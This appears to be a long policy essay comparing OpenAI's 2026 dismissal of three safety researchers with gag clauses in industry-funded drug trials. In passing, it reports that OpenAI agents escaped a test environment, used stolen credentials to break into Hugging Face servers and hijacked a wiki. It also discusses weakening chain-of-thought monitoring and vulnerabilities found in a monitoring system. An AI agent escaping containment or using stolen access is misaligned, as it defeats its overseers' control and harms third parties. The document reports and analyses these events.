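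A full register would be harder to run for AI than for drugs. A drug trial has a clear start, when the first patient enrols, whereas an AI researcher may try five ideas in a morning and abandon four, so registering every experiment would be unreasonable. But labs also run formal tests for a fixed list of dangers before they release a model, and they could publish that list in advance. If a lab said in March that it would test a model for help with pathogens and its report in May did not mention pathogens, readers would know to ask for the result.

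## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them say the company told them the problem was how they had talked to outside safety groups. Publication review covers papers, posts and talks, but safety researchers also tell outsiders a great deal in calls, meetings and messages that aren't reviewed beforehand.

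### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it. They are hardly neutral, but the order of the two announcements is easy to check.

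OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in for six days, which critics thought was too short. METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. A good contact matters a great deal to evaluators who have little time to find out which logs exist.

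Korbak and Balesni also worked on a second sensitive subject, monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. In July 2025 they and Jasmine Wang, the third researcher OpenAI later dismissed, co-authored a paper describing this as a useful but fragile safeguard. A year later the safeguard was getting weaker. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models was harder to monitor, and Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies not to let the problem get worse. On 1 September 2026 The Information published a report on security concerns about a secret technique behind Astra, which meant OpenAI had to explain a leak.

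Meanwhile, AI companies were promising outsiders more access. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies' commitments included partnering with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that broke it would presumably face embarrassment but no legal action.

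Koch says OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

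### The two accounts

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on its work. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and argue that the way OpenAI dismissed them has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter and the accompanying posts give a different explanation for each dismissal.

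| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI told him this verbally, not in writing. | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. |
| Balesni, who worked on alignment tests and the cross-company commitments | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". | He coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. |
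| Wang, a programme manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email. | She had permission to do so for recruiting and later asked IT to remove her access, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |

OpenAI replied the next day but did not address each researcher's case separately. It wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns (Welborn, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR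 or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was making up the relevant policies as it went along. They could both be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule against disclosing confidential information but no specific rule on what Korbak could tell METR. Almost any frank conversation with METR could then have broken the general rule, and his job required such conversations.

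OpenAI's statement that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns is consistent with what Balesni says he was told, because an employer can welcome a concern that an employee brings to the board and still dismiss her for taking it to an outside group. Balesni also says he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, but that is his inference, not something the company told him.

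Wang's case has the least to do with outsiders. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her partly over a mistake she had reported herself, which would discourage other employees from reporting theirs. But the company has told reporters that the three broke rules on "accessing" sensitive information as well as on handling it, and it may know of more than one email. Its mail server probably has a record of what she opened and when, but outsiders can't see it.

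### The Signal chats and what is still unknown

On 22 October the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises the report and adds that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs through Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

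This is the strongest public evidence on OpenAI's side. OpenAI treats the use of unauthorised channels as misconduct, and a researcher who deletes her messages can't prove that she removed the sensitive details. But it is weak evidence that the researchers leaked anything, because many careful people set their messages to disappear in case someone steals their phone. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. That might explain both the phone searches and the speed of the dismissals.

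The public still doesn't know the answers to several basic questions:

- What did the researchers share, and with whom? Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is vague enough to cover a trade secret or a widely known fact.
- Who gave The Information its story? The three deny it and say that the article undermined their own work on limiting models that are hard to monitor.
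- Did any of them see or share a memo meant for the board? They say that this rumour rests on a mistaken assumption and that OpenAI never put it to them.
- Did other staff use Signal to talk to outsiders, and did OpenAI dismiss any of them?

To tell a security dismissal from retaliation, it is most useful to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used the app for work. If dozens of employees did so and only three prominent safety researchers were dismissed for it, the breach looks like a pretext. If OpenAI had dismissed people from its product teams for the same thing, its account would be much easier to believe.

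### How OpenAI could punish them without a non-disparagement clause

OpenAI had dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024, and the three researchers criticised the company freely within days of losing their jobs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Nothing suggests that a promise not to criticise the company played any part in the dispute.

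OpenAI's confidentiality rules gave it grounds to dismiss the researchers, and American employment law generally lets an employer dismiss people without proving misconduct or giving written reasons. The researchers presumably also lost their unvested equity. A company that can dismiss researchers and cancel their unvested equity has little need to forbid criticism.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for the three researchers to defend themselves. Balesni could try to show that he had removed the sensitive details by publishing what he sent, but if even the edited material was confidential, publishing it could break his agreement and give OpenAI evidence against him. OpenAI can say that the breach went beyond what the letter covers without explaining how. It may have good reasons for keeping quiet, such as protecting the secrets involved or avoiding a defamation claim, but readers are left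 to compare the researchers' detailed account with OpenAI's short one, without the evidence to check either.

The phone searches show that moving a conversation to a private device may not keep it from an employer. OpenAI may not have the right to demand an unlocked phone, but an employee who refuses can expect the company to suspect that she is hiding something. An employee who wants to consult an outside expert about a risk has to assume that her employer might one day read the messages or ask why she deleted them.

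It is harder to measure how much the dismissals have frightened other staff. The claim that colleagues are afraid to speak comes from the three dismissed researchers, who have the most reason to make it but probably know those colleagues well. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition named after a term Wang coined. Organisers could roughly test the claim by circulating a similar petition now and counting how many of the same people sign.

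### Whether the law should protect talking to evaluators

Existing law probably doesn't protect what the three are said to have done. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote a few days after the dismissals that California law protects whistleblowers from being fired for reporting to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not for going to private groups or the press. He wrote that such disclosures are "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be. He added that OpenAI could still have been wrong to dismiss the researchers, and that he would wait for more facts before judging. Nolan agrees that the researchers are unlikely to qualify for protection.

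OpenAI's reason for each dismissal therefore matters a great deal. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and executives. He might have a claim if a court found that OpenAI dismissed him for raising a danger in those conversations, because that would be internal reporting, but probably not if it dismissed him for what he told outsiders. OpenAI cites the handling of information, the reason the law restricts least. A company with a sound reason would cite it too, so this isn't evidence of a cover story.

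Bullock doesn't explain in his post why such disclosures should stay unprotected, but his institute's objection to very broad whistleblower laws suggests a reason. A rival could obtain a lab's secrets by setting up a "safety group" and inviting staff to confide in it. Even an honest group may have poor security or employ people who later join a competitor. Governments can require officials to keep secrets and prosecute them if they don't, while a private group has no duty to keep the company's secrets unless it has signed an agreement to do so.

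One argument for protecting staff who share warnings with outside experts is that those experts can assess them faster than officials can. An official who received Korbak's analysis of why a model's reasoning had become harder to monitor might need months to find someone who could judge it, whereas METR could do so in an afternoon. The researchers argue that staff who can work closely with outside experts without fear are "an essential safety mechanism". Koch adds that companies left to police themselves will share what they like and hide the rest. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident, in which its agents hijacked a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found it.

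The wiki case is a better argument for independent investigation than for legal protection of leaks, because the outsiders found the incident, as far as we know, without an employee's help.

A better example comes from the pilot in which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. METR found vulnerabilities in an older version of the system. OpenAI told METR that the ones affecting live systems had been patched, but METR said it had not evaluated this. An engineer who knew that a patch had failed would be the obvious person to tell METR. But if OpenAI had not authorised her to discuss it, she would risk her job by doing so, and on Bullock's reading no law would help her. She could report it to a regulator, but the regulator might then need METR to explain the report.

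A law could protect some outside disclosures without protecting all of them. Federal trade secrets immunity can already cover what an employee tells a lawyer in confidence, and lawyers are private people with a professional duty to keep secrets. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to disclosures made to evaluators that accept a comparable duty and meet security standards, but only for evidence of severe risks. This would protect the engineer with the failed patch but not someone who sent a new model's design to a friend in the field, even if the friend was a respected safety researcher.

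Such a law would not clearly have protected any of the three. Korbak would have had the strongest case if what he told METR was evidence of a severe risk. Wang's dispute was about an inbox, and Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies, which is closer to diplomacy than to whistleblowing.

### Written rules of access

The researchers asked OpenAI for something simpler than a new law. They want it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do this in a few pages, and the rules would need to cover at least the following:

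- **People.** Which staff may talk to which evaluators, by name or by role.
- **Subjects.** What staff may discuss without asking, such as test results and incident logs, and what always needs permission, such as training methods.
- **Channels.** Which apps they may use, and how long the company and the evaluator keep the messages.
- **Delays.** Who decides doubtful cases, and what happens if nobody answers. During a six-day investigation, a manager who takes a week to reply has in effect refused.
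- **Mistakes.** What happens to an employee who shares too much in good faith and reports it promptly.

Rules like these would have settled much of the dispute about Korbak, because either OpenAI could point to the rule he broke or he could show that he had followed it. They would also protect the company, since an employee who ignored a clear list of approved apps would have little excuse. They would have helped Balesni only if they covered other labs, as well as safety groups that were not evaluating OpenAI at the time. Permission to share incident logs with Redwood, for example, would not obviously allow private chats about a new model with Greenblatt, who has worked there. A working IT department would have helped Wang more than a rule about evaluators, though a rule on honest mistakes might have helped her.

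The list of subjects would be the hardest part to agree on, because evidence of risk can overlap with trade secrets. OpenAI disclosed in its white paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor, so the company evidently thinks it can publish that conclusion. But to judge whether the next model will be worse, an evaluator would also want to know the cause, which may be a secret design. As a compromise, OpenAI could let a few named evaluators see the design on its premises and publish only what it means for safety.

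Such rules could help the tester with the pathogen result if METR was already examining the model. If they allowed her to share any test result that bore on a severe risk, she could tell METR about hers the same day, even against her manager's wishes. If they allowed her to share only documents the company had approved for release, she would be no better off, and a manager could cite the rules to stop her. A company writing the rules alone has an incentive to choose the second version, which is a good reason for the evaluators to help draft them.

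### Inquiries and changes since the dismissals

Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals outrageous and said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency. A single member of Congress can ask for answers but generally can't compel them. The other official inquiries are mainly about what OpenAI's systems did. In the week of the dismissals, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of a broader investigation into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

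These inquiries could still matter to researchers because staff can lawfully speak to the investigators. An employee who is not allowed to tell METR about a failed patch could tell Bonta's investigators, who could then call METR as an expert. This route is slow and depends on officials asking the right questions, but the employee would have much better legal protection.

In their letter, the researchers neither threaten a lawsuit nor ask for their jobs back. A retaliation claim would be one of the few ways to find out what happened, because their lawyers could demand records of the internal investigation and of how the company handled similar cases. However, much of that evidence would probably stay sealed.

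*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced OpenAI's safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang had helped lead the safety cases programme before the company dismissed her. In October OpenAI had also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give more details in the coming weeks.

Those contracts will probably decide what the company must show the assessors, which is different from what its staff may tell them. A contract between OpenAI and an assessor binds only those two, and an employee generally can't rely on it if OpenAI fires her for being too frank. She would be much safer if OpenAI copied the contract's permissions into its staff policies and promised in writing not to punish anyone who stayed within them.

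## Gag clauses in industry-funded clinical trials

The contracts that AI labs are negotiating with outside assessors resemble ones that drug companies have signed with university doctors for decades. To find out whether a medicine works, a drug company usually pays doctors at universities and teaching hospitals to test it on patients. The company is called the trial's sponsor, and the doctors who run the trial are called investigators. The contract between them settles who owns the data and who may publish the results. Each trial has a protocol, a written plan for treating and measuring the patients, which an ethics committee must approve.

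A gag clause is a contract term that lets the sponsor block, delay or alter publication. It works much like the publication review that AI labs impose on their staff, except that the sponsor usually doesn't employ the researchers it restricts.

Sponsors have good reasons for wanting some control over publication. They may need to file for a patent before a paper discloses the invention, and results from one hospital in a large trial can mislead. Kevin Schulman, a Duke University professor who studied these contracts, asked what anyone could learn from analysing 50 patients in a trial of 10,000 (Relias Media's *Duke: Industry-sponsored studies may be trouble*). But neither reason requires a veto. The University of California gave sponsors 30 days to comment on a paper and 60 more if they wanted to apply for a patent, according to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical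 journal JAMA. The combined 90 days is about half as long as the embargo DeepMind put on some of its papers in 2025.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drugs

In the 1980s Synthroid, a synthetic thyroid hormone, dominated its American market, partly because its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that cheaper versions were not equivalent. In 1987 Flint asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with three rivals. She had already published a letter preferring the brand-name products, and both she and Flint expected Synthroid to prove better.

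Dong signed the contract in May 1988. Under it, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University rules forbade such terms, but Dong assumed the clause was routine. The university did not generally require a central office to check these contracts until 1993.

By the end of 1990 the results showed that all four drugs delivered the hormone equally well. Dong's team estimated that switching patients to the cheaper versions could save $356 million a year. Over the next four years Boots, which had taken over Flint, alleged scores of flaws in the study and complained to the university's chancellor, but two university investigations found only minor problems. In August 1994 the university told Boots there was no reason to suppress the paper.

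JAMA accepted the paper that November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. According to the consumer group Public Citizen's 1996 *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, a research director at the company had telephoned one of the authors, Francis Greenspan, and threatened to sue. The company denied making threats. A university lawyer had earlier assured Dong that the clause would not stop her publishing and that the university would defend her. In January a new legal team told her the university would not defend her, and she withdrew the paper twelve days before it was due out.

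Two months later the chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. Company employees then published the UCSF data in a journal that one of them helped to edit, without acknowledging the people who had collected the data. They used a different analysis and concluded that the drugs were not therapeutically equivalent. For nearly two years, doctors could read the company's version of the study, but the researchers who had done the work could not publish theirs. When the American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask Knoll to release the paper, Greenspan stayed away, partly because the clause forbade him to discuss it. The association, which got more than 60 per cent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against asking.

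Dong's paper came out because of pressure from the press and a regulator. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. On 7 November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll that it had broken the law by promoting Synthroid as superior, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Less than three weeks later, Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after the team had its results. Public Citizen estimated the cost to American buyers at $258 million or more between 1993 and 1996 alone. It assumed that Synthroid's market share would have dropped from 85 to 25 per cent, which may overestimate how readily doctors change what they prescribe.

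Rennie doubts that Boots would have sued if the university had told Dong to publish and stood behind her, because a lawsuit would have brought the company terrible publicity. But he is not neutral, since he was an editor at the journal the paper was withdrawn from, and the university had real reason to fear large damages. The university could have asked a judge to rule on the clause, but the researchers feared a long court battle and doubted that the university would protect them afterwards, so the clause was never tested in court.

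### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, studied deferiprone, a drug meant to remove the excess iron that builds up in people who need regular blood transfusions. The drug company Apotex sponsored two of her trials. The 1993 contract for one let Apotex control communication of the data until a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The 1995 contract for the other had no confidentiality clause, according to *The Olivieri Report* (2001), which presents the findings of an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

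The problem appeared in the trial without the gag clause. By early 1996, liver tests suggested that the drug was losing its effect in 12 of 19 patients, and Olivieri prepared a report for the hospital's ethics board. On 12 February Apotex agreed that the board should see the data. Two days later it called the report "premature" and asked her to recast it as an interim account of "variability in response". Google's lawyers later had Carlini and his co-authors make a similar change, replacing "dangers" with "risks", but the ethics board needed Olivieri's report to decide whether patients were safe.

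She refused, and the chair of the ethics board directed her to inform the patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials on 24 May 1996 and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else about the risk. The company said the two sides had a scientific disagreement and that it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients".

CAUT's inquiry concluded that if an investigator has reasonable grounds to believe she has found a risk, patients who don't know about it can't give informed consent to stay in the trial, even if she later turns out to be wrong. Apotex may have sincerely disagreed with the investigator, since it thought about three-quarters of the patients were responding adequately, but the inquiry considered this irrelevant.

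Olivieri told her patients anyway. In early 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and told patients and regulators about it too. She also presented her findings at a scientific meeting, though Apotex tried to stop her, and published them in 1998. But Apotex's warnings did restrict her. When Rennie was writing about her case in 1997, she declined to speak to him on her lawyer's advice.

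She got little help from the institutions she worked for. The university acknowledged a duty to defend her academic freedom, but it made some ineffective requests to Apotex in 1996 and did little more until 1999. It was also negotiating with Apotex over what would have been the largest donation in its history. Her legal support came from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, whose lawyers' job was to limit her liability, not to defend the public's interest in her findings. Four colleagues at the hospital campaigned for her. Her co-investigator, Gideon Koren, kept his research funding from Apotex and published papers calling the drug effective and safe without disclosing that support. He also sent anonymous letters disparaging her and her supporters.

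In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as director of its programme for inherited blood diseases. Scientists abroad and the teachers' association protested, and the university's president mediated an agreement that month. The agreement restored her authority over research and patient care and promised her financial support if Apotex sued. When the inquiry reported, Apotex had still not withdrawn any of its warnings.

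The teachers' association had taken her side, so its inquiry could be accused of bias. An earlier review set up by the hospital had criticised her for not reporting the second risk to the ethics board. The association's inquiry found that she had no duty to report it by then, because the trials had ended and the board no longer had authority over the patients' treatment. This finding seems convincing because it depends on dates that anyone with the documents can check.

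### James Kahn and the HIV treatment

Remune was a vaccine-like treatment that its maker, Immune Response, hoped would strengthen the immune systems of people already infected with HIV. James Kahn of UCSF led a trial of it with 2,527 patients at 77 medical centres. UCSF (2000) reported that in May 1999 an independent monitoring board found no sign of benefit, and the researchers stopped the trial five months early.

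In January 2000 the company told the researchers that it would keep the final data and have its own consultant analyse them. When they objected, it offered to hand over the data if they gave it a veto over publications. Since the company asked for a veto, the contract presumably didn't already give it one. The researchers refused and wrote their paper from the data the monitoring board had used. They estimated that these included 95 per cent of the cases in which the disease had progressed.

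The company saw a draft in July and went to arbitration on 1 September to block publication. It claimed $7 million to $10 million from Kahn and the university for the harm it said publication would do. JAMA published the paper on 1 November anyway.

The scientific dispute concerned 250 patients who had given blood more often than the others. According to a note by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), the company's analysis showed that the virus had fallen further in those who received the drug, and the company regarded leaving this out as scientific misconduct. In *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), Kahn replied that the paper did cover these patients, using the method set out in the protocol, whereas the company had picked particular dates after seeing the data. Kahn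 has the better argument, because someone who chooses dates after seeing the data can often find a favorable result by chance.

Immune Response also argued that the paper should not have been published until all the trial's investigators had reviewed it, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. UCSF says the company repeatedly refused to provide the investigators' addresses, which would undermine an otherwise reasonable objection.

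The company's shares fell 23 per cent the day after it announced the arbitration, in the same week that the paper appeared. This cut its market value by $39.4 million, several times the damages it was claiming. Investors already knew that the trial had stopped early, so some of the fall may have been a reaction to the dispute.

The university had refused to defend Dong, but it backed Kahn and filed a counterclaim arguing that its agreements with the company allowed it to publish. The company dropped its suit in September 2001 (KFF Health News, *Immune Response Corp. Drops Suit Against UCSF*, 2001). Kahn probably benefited from Dong's experience. In late 1995 UCSF had issued guidelines urging researchers not to sign clauses like hers, and it had since learned how bad it looked to abandon a researcher. But Kahn's contract was also easier to defend than Dong's, so it is unclear from the two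 cases whether the wording or the university's resolve mattered more.

### How common the clauses were

These disputes became known because the researchers fought. A researcher who signed a gag clause and quietly dropped a paper would not have made the news, so these cases are little help in estimating how many signed one. Others have tried to find out by asking universities and reading trial documents.

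Schulman and his colleagues interviewed officials at 108 US medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002. They asked what share of each school's contracts for trials at several hospitals contained protections that medical journal editors had recommended a few months before. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) gives the figures for the median school:

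- 1 per cent of its contracts guaranteed that the authors of the main paper could see all the trial's data.
- 40 per cent had any provision on who controlled the text.
- Fewer than 1 per cent guaranteed publication and provided for an independent committee to oversee it.

KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies* (2002) quoted Schulman as saying that the schools "feel almost powerless in these contracts". But a contract that doesn't guarantee publication might not forbid it either, and the survey did not document any case of a company blocking a paper.

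In a 2004 survey by Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert, about 85 per cent of the 107 participating medical schools said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it, according to *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016). This is only partly reassuring, because the officials were describing what they would accept, and researchers can sign contracts that their university's rules forbid, as Dong did at the University of California.

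Protocols are better evidence because they don't depend on what officials remember or want to admit, but they are hard to get. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) used files from ethics committees in Denmark after failing to get access to protocols in Britain. Their paper, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, is the Danish version of a study in JAMA. They compared the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that the committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the published papers, then examined 44 protocols from 2004. Kasenda and colleagues compared protocols with published papers for 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003.

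The newest of these studies, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), used freedom of information requests to get the documents for 42 Danish trials that committees had approved in 2012 and 2013.

| Study | Protocols | How many restricted publication |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 from Denmark, 1994–95 | 40 (91%) |
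| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 from Denmark, 2004 | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 from three countries, 2000–03, that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 from Denmark, 2012–13 | 30 (71%) |

The share of trials restricting publication is lower in the last row because the mix of trials is different. Ten of the 42 had only partial industry support, and just one of those restricted publication. Of the 32 that companies sponsored fully, 29 (91 per cent) restricted publication, the same share as in Denmark almost two decades earlier.

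These percentages overstate how many researchers were gagged, because they include protocols that only let the company read a draft and comment on it. Kasenda and colleagues meant to count vetoes separately, but the protocols' wording was often so ambiguous that they merged the two groups. The Danish figures allow a stricter count. In 22 of the 44 protocols from 1994 and 1995, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper. By 2004 the share was 61 per cent, according to Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). In the 2012 and 2013 trials, sponsors could delay publication in half of the protocols, and in 13 of the 42 the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. So real gag clauses seem to have applied to about half of these trials.

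A trial's protocol may not fully show what a researcher is free to publish. Schulman points out that the contract usually prevails if the two conflict. A researcher whose protocol promises her freedom to publish could have signed it away in her contract, and one with a restrictive protocol could have negotiated better contract terms.

It is much harder to tell how often sponsors used these rights, because Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether a company had ever stopped them from publishing. Their figures do allow a rough comparison. They found published papers for 61 per cent of the trials with restrictions and 72 per cent of those whose protocols left investigators free to publish. But the second group had only 39 trials, and four fewer published papers in that group would have closed the gap.

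Rennie describes a survey by David Blumenthal and colleagues in which 410 of about 2,100 American life scientists said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of these 410, 28 per cent, or about one in twenty of everyone who answered, had done so to slow the spread of results that someone didn't want known. The survey doesn't show whether the sponsor or the scientist wanted the delay.

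### What the published papers left out

Readers could rarely tell from a published paper that the sponsor had any say over it. None of the 44 Danish papers from the earlier group mentioned the sponsor's rights. In the larger study, Kasenda and colleagues found published papers for 240 trials whose protocols restricted publication. Of these, 177 didn't mention a publication agreement, 45 reported the restriction, and 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they wished.

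Even the papers that claimed independence were unreliable. The researchers could check the protocols for 25 papers whose authors suggested they had worked without constraints, and 18 of the protocols contradicted them. Some authors may have negotiated better terms later, or meant only that the company had not interfered. Others may have forgotten the clause or thought it too ordinary to mention, as Dong had when she signed hers.

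Paludan-Müller and colleagues found no mention in the consent documents for the 30 trials with restrictions that the company could limit what the investigators published. Many people join trials partly to help future patients, so they might reasonably want to know that the results could stay hidden. Paludan-Müller's team also had to sign confidentiality agreements to get the protocols, so they could not publish detailed examples of the restrictions.

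Both findings would be worth testing at AI labs. Someone could measure how common gag clauses are by collecting the contracts between labs and outside evaluators and counting how many let the lab block, delay or alter a report. These contracts would be hard to get, because the researchers who studied drug trials got their documents from ethics committees, and no comparable body holds copies of the AI contracts.

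Testing how rarely papers mention the restrictions would be easier. Anyone could count how many of a few hundred safety papers and evaluation reports disclose that a lab reviewed the text, what it was allowed to change, and whether the authors hold its stock or have promised not to criticise it. Most probably contain few such disclosures, given that OpenAI's old exit agreements forbade signers even to reveal them. But researchers would also need the contracts to find papers that wrongly claim independence.

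### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Dong, Olivieri and Kahn all worked for someone other than the sponsor. Apotex could end Olivieri's trials and threaten to sue her, but it could not fire her. An AI lab employs its researchers and owns their results, so it can punish them without going to court, as the three safety researchers at OpenAI found. This makes lab staff more vulnerable than trial investigators, though a separate employer helps only if it supports its researchers. Kahn's did, but Dong's withdrew its support at the last moment and Olivieri's gave her little help for more than two years. Universities depend on companies for money, and Rennie suspected that some of Dong's colleagues worried that her stand would drive sponsors away.

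Lab staff also have more of their own money at stake than trial investigators, who may rely on a sponsor for grants, as Koren did, but don't usually hold much of their wealth in its shares. A fall in share price as steep as Immune Response's would cost most investigators little.

Olivieri's duty to speak was much clearer because she had patients. She knew who was at risk, and an ethics board with authority over her research directed her to tell them. The lab tester with the pathogen result is worried about people she will never meet, and no outside board can direct her to warn them. Her lab could therefore more easily persuade her, or she could persuade herself, that someone else should decide whether to speak.

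Drug companies also answer to a regulator that can control what they sell and how they advertise it. After resisting the university for years, Knoll gave way within weeks of the FDA's letter. AI labs face official investigations too, but they generally don't need an agency's permission to release a model, so they have less reason to keep officials happy.

AI labs have a better argument for reading drafts than most trial sponsors do. An evaluator's report on a model may reveal how the lab trained it, whereas a rival can usually copy little from the results of a drug trial, which show whether the drug works but not how to make it.

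The comparison works better for outside evaluators such as METR than for lab employees, because an evaluator, like a trial investigator, has its own employer and depends on the company for access. Kahn's contract, according to his university, allowed him to publish, but the company had the final data and refused to hand them over. He could write his paper only because the independent monitoring board had already received most of the results. An evaluator with the right to publish could be worse off than Kahn if the lab kept all the logs, so the evaluator's contract should also specify which data the lab must provide and by when.

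## How clinical trials were reformed, and what changed

Medical journals, universities and governments have spent the past 25 years changing the rules for clinical trials, partly in response to disputes like Dong's and Olivieri's. Some reforms freed investigators to publish results that a sponsor would rather hide, while others required sponsors to disclose their trials whether or not investigators wanted to speak. Anyone who wants the public to hear about risks inside AI labs can choose between the same two approaches, and medicine has tried both long enough to compare them.

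| Reform | Whom it bound | Who enforced it | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' statement, 2001 | Authors who wanted to publish in the editors' journals | The editors | Freed investigators |
| University contract standards | A university's researchers and contracts office | The university | Freed investigators |
| New York's settlement with GlaxoSmithKline, 2004 | One company | The state's attorney general | Compelled disclosure |
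| Journal editors' registration rule, 2004 | Anyone who wanted to publish a trial in the editors' journals | The editors | Compelled disclosure |
| US law of 2007 and its 2017 rule | Sponsors of most drug and device trials | The FDA | Compelled disclosure |
| European guideline of 2012 and regulation applied from 2022 | Sponsors of drug trials in the EU | Mainly national regulators | Compelled disclosure |

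### Freeing investigators to publish

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) published *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, in which the editors of several leading medical journals said they would not review or publish studies whose terms gave the sponsor "sole control of the data" or let it withhold publication. They still thought sponsors should have time to read a draft before publication, perhaps 30 to 60 days. Many planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had seen the data and controlled the decision to publish.

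The rule gave investigators bargaining power. Someone who received a contract like Dong's could reply that no leading journal would take the paper, and a sponsor that wanted a paper to show doctors had a reason to change the clause. But the rule did not help investigators whose sponsors preferred no paper at all, because editors can only reject papers that are submitted. It also relied on authors to describe their contracts accurately, and many did not.

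There is little sign that the statement changed what sponsors asked for. The Danish protocols from 2004 restricted publication about as often as those from a decade earlier.

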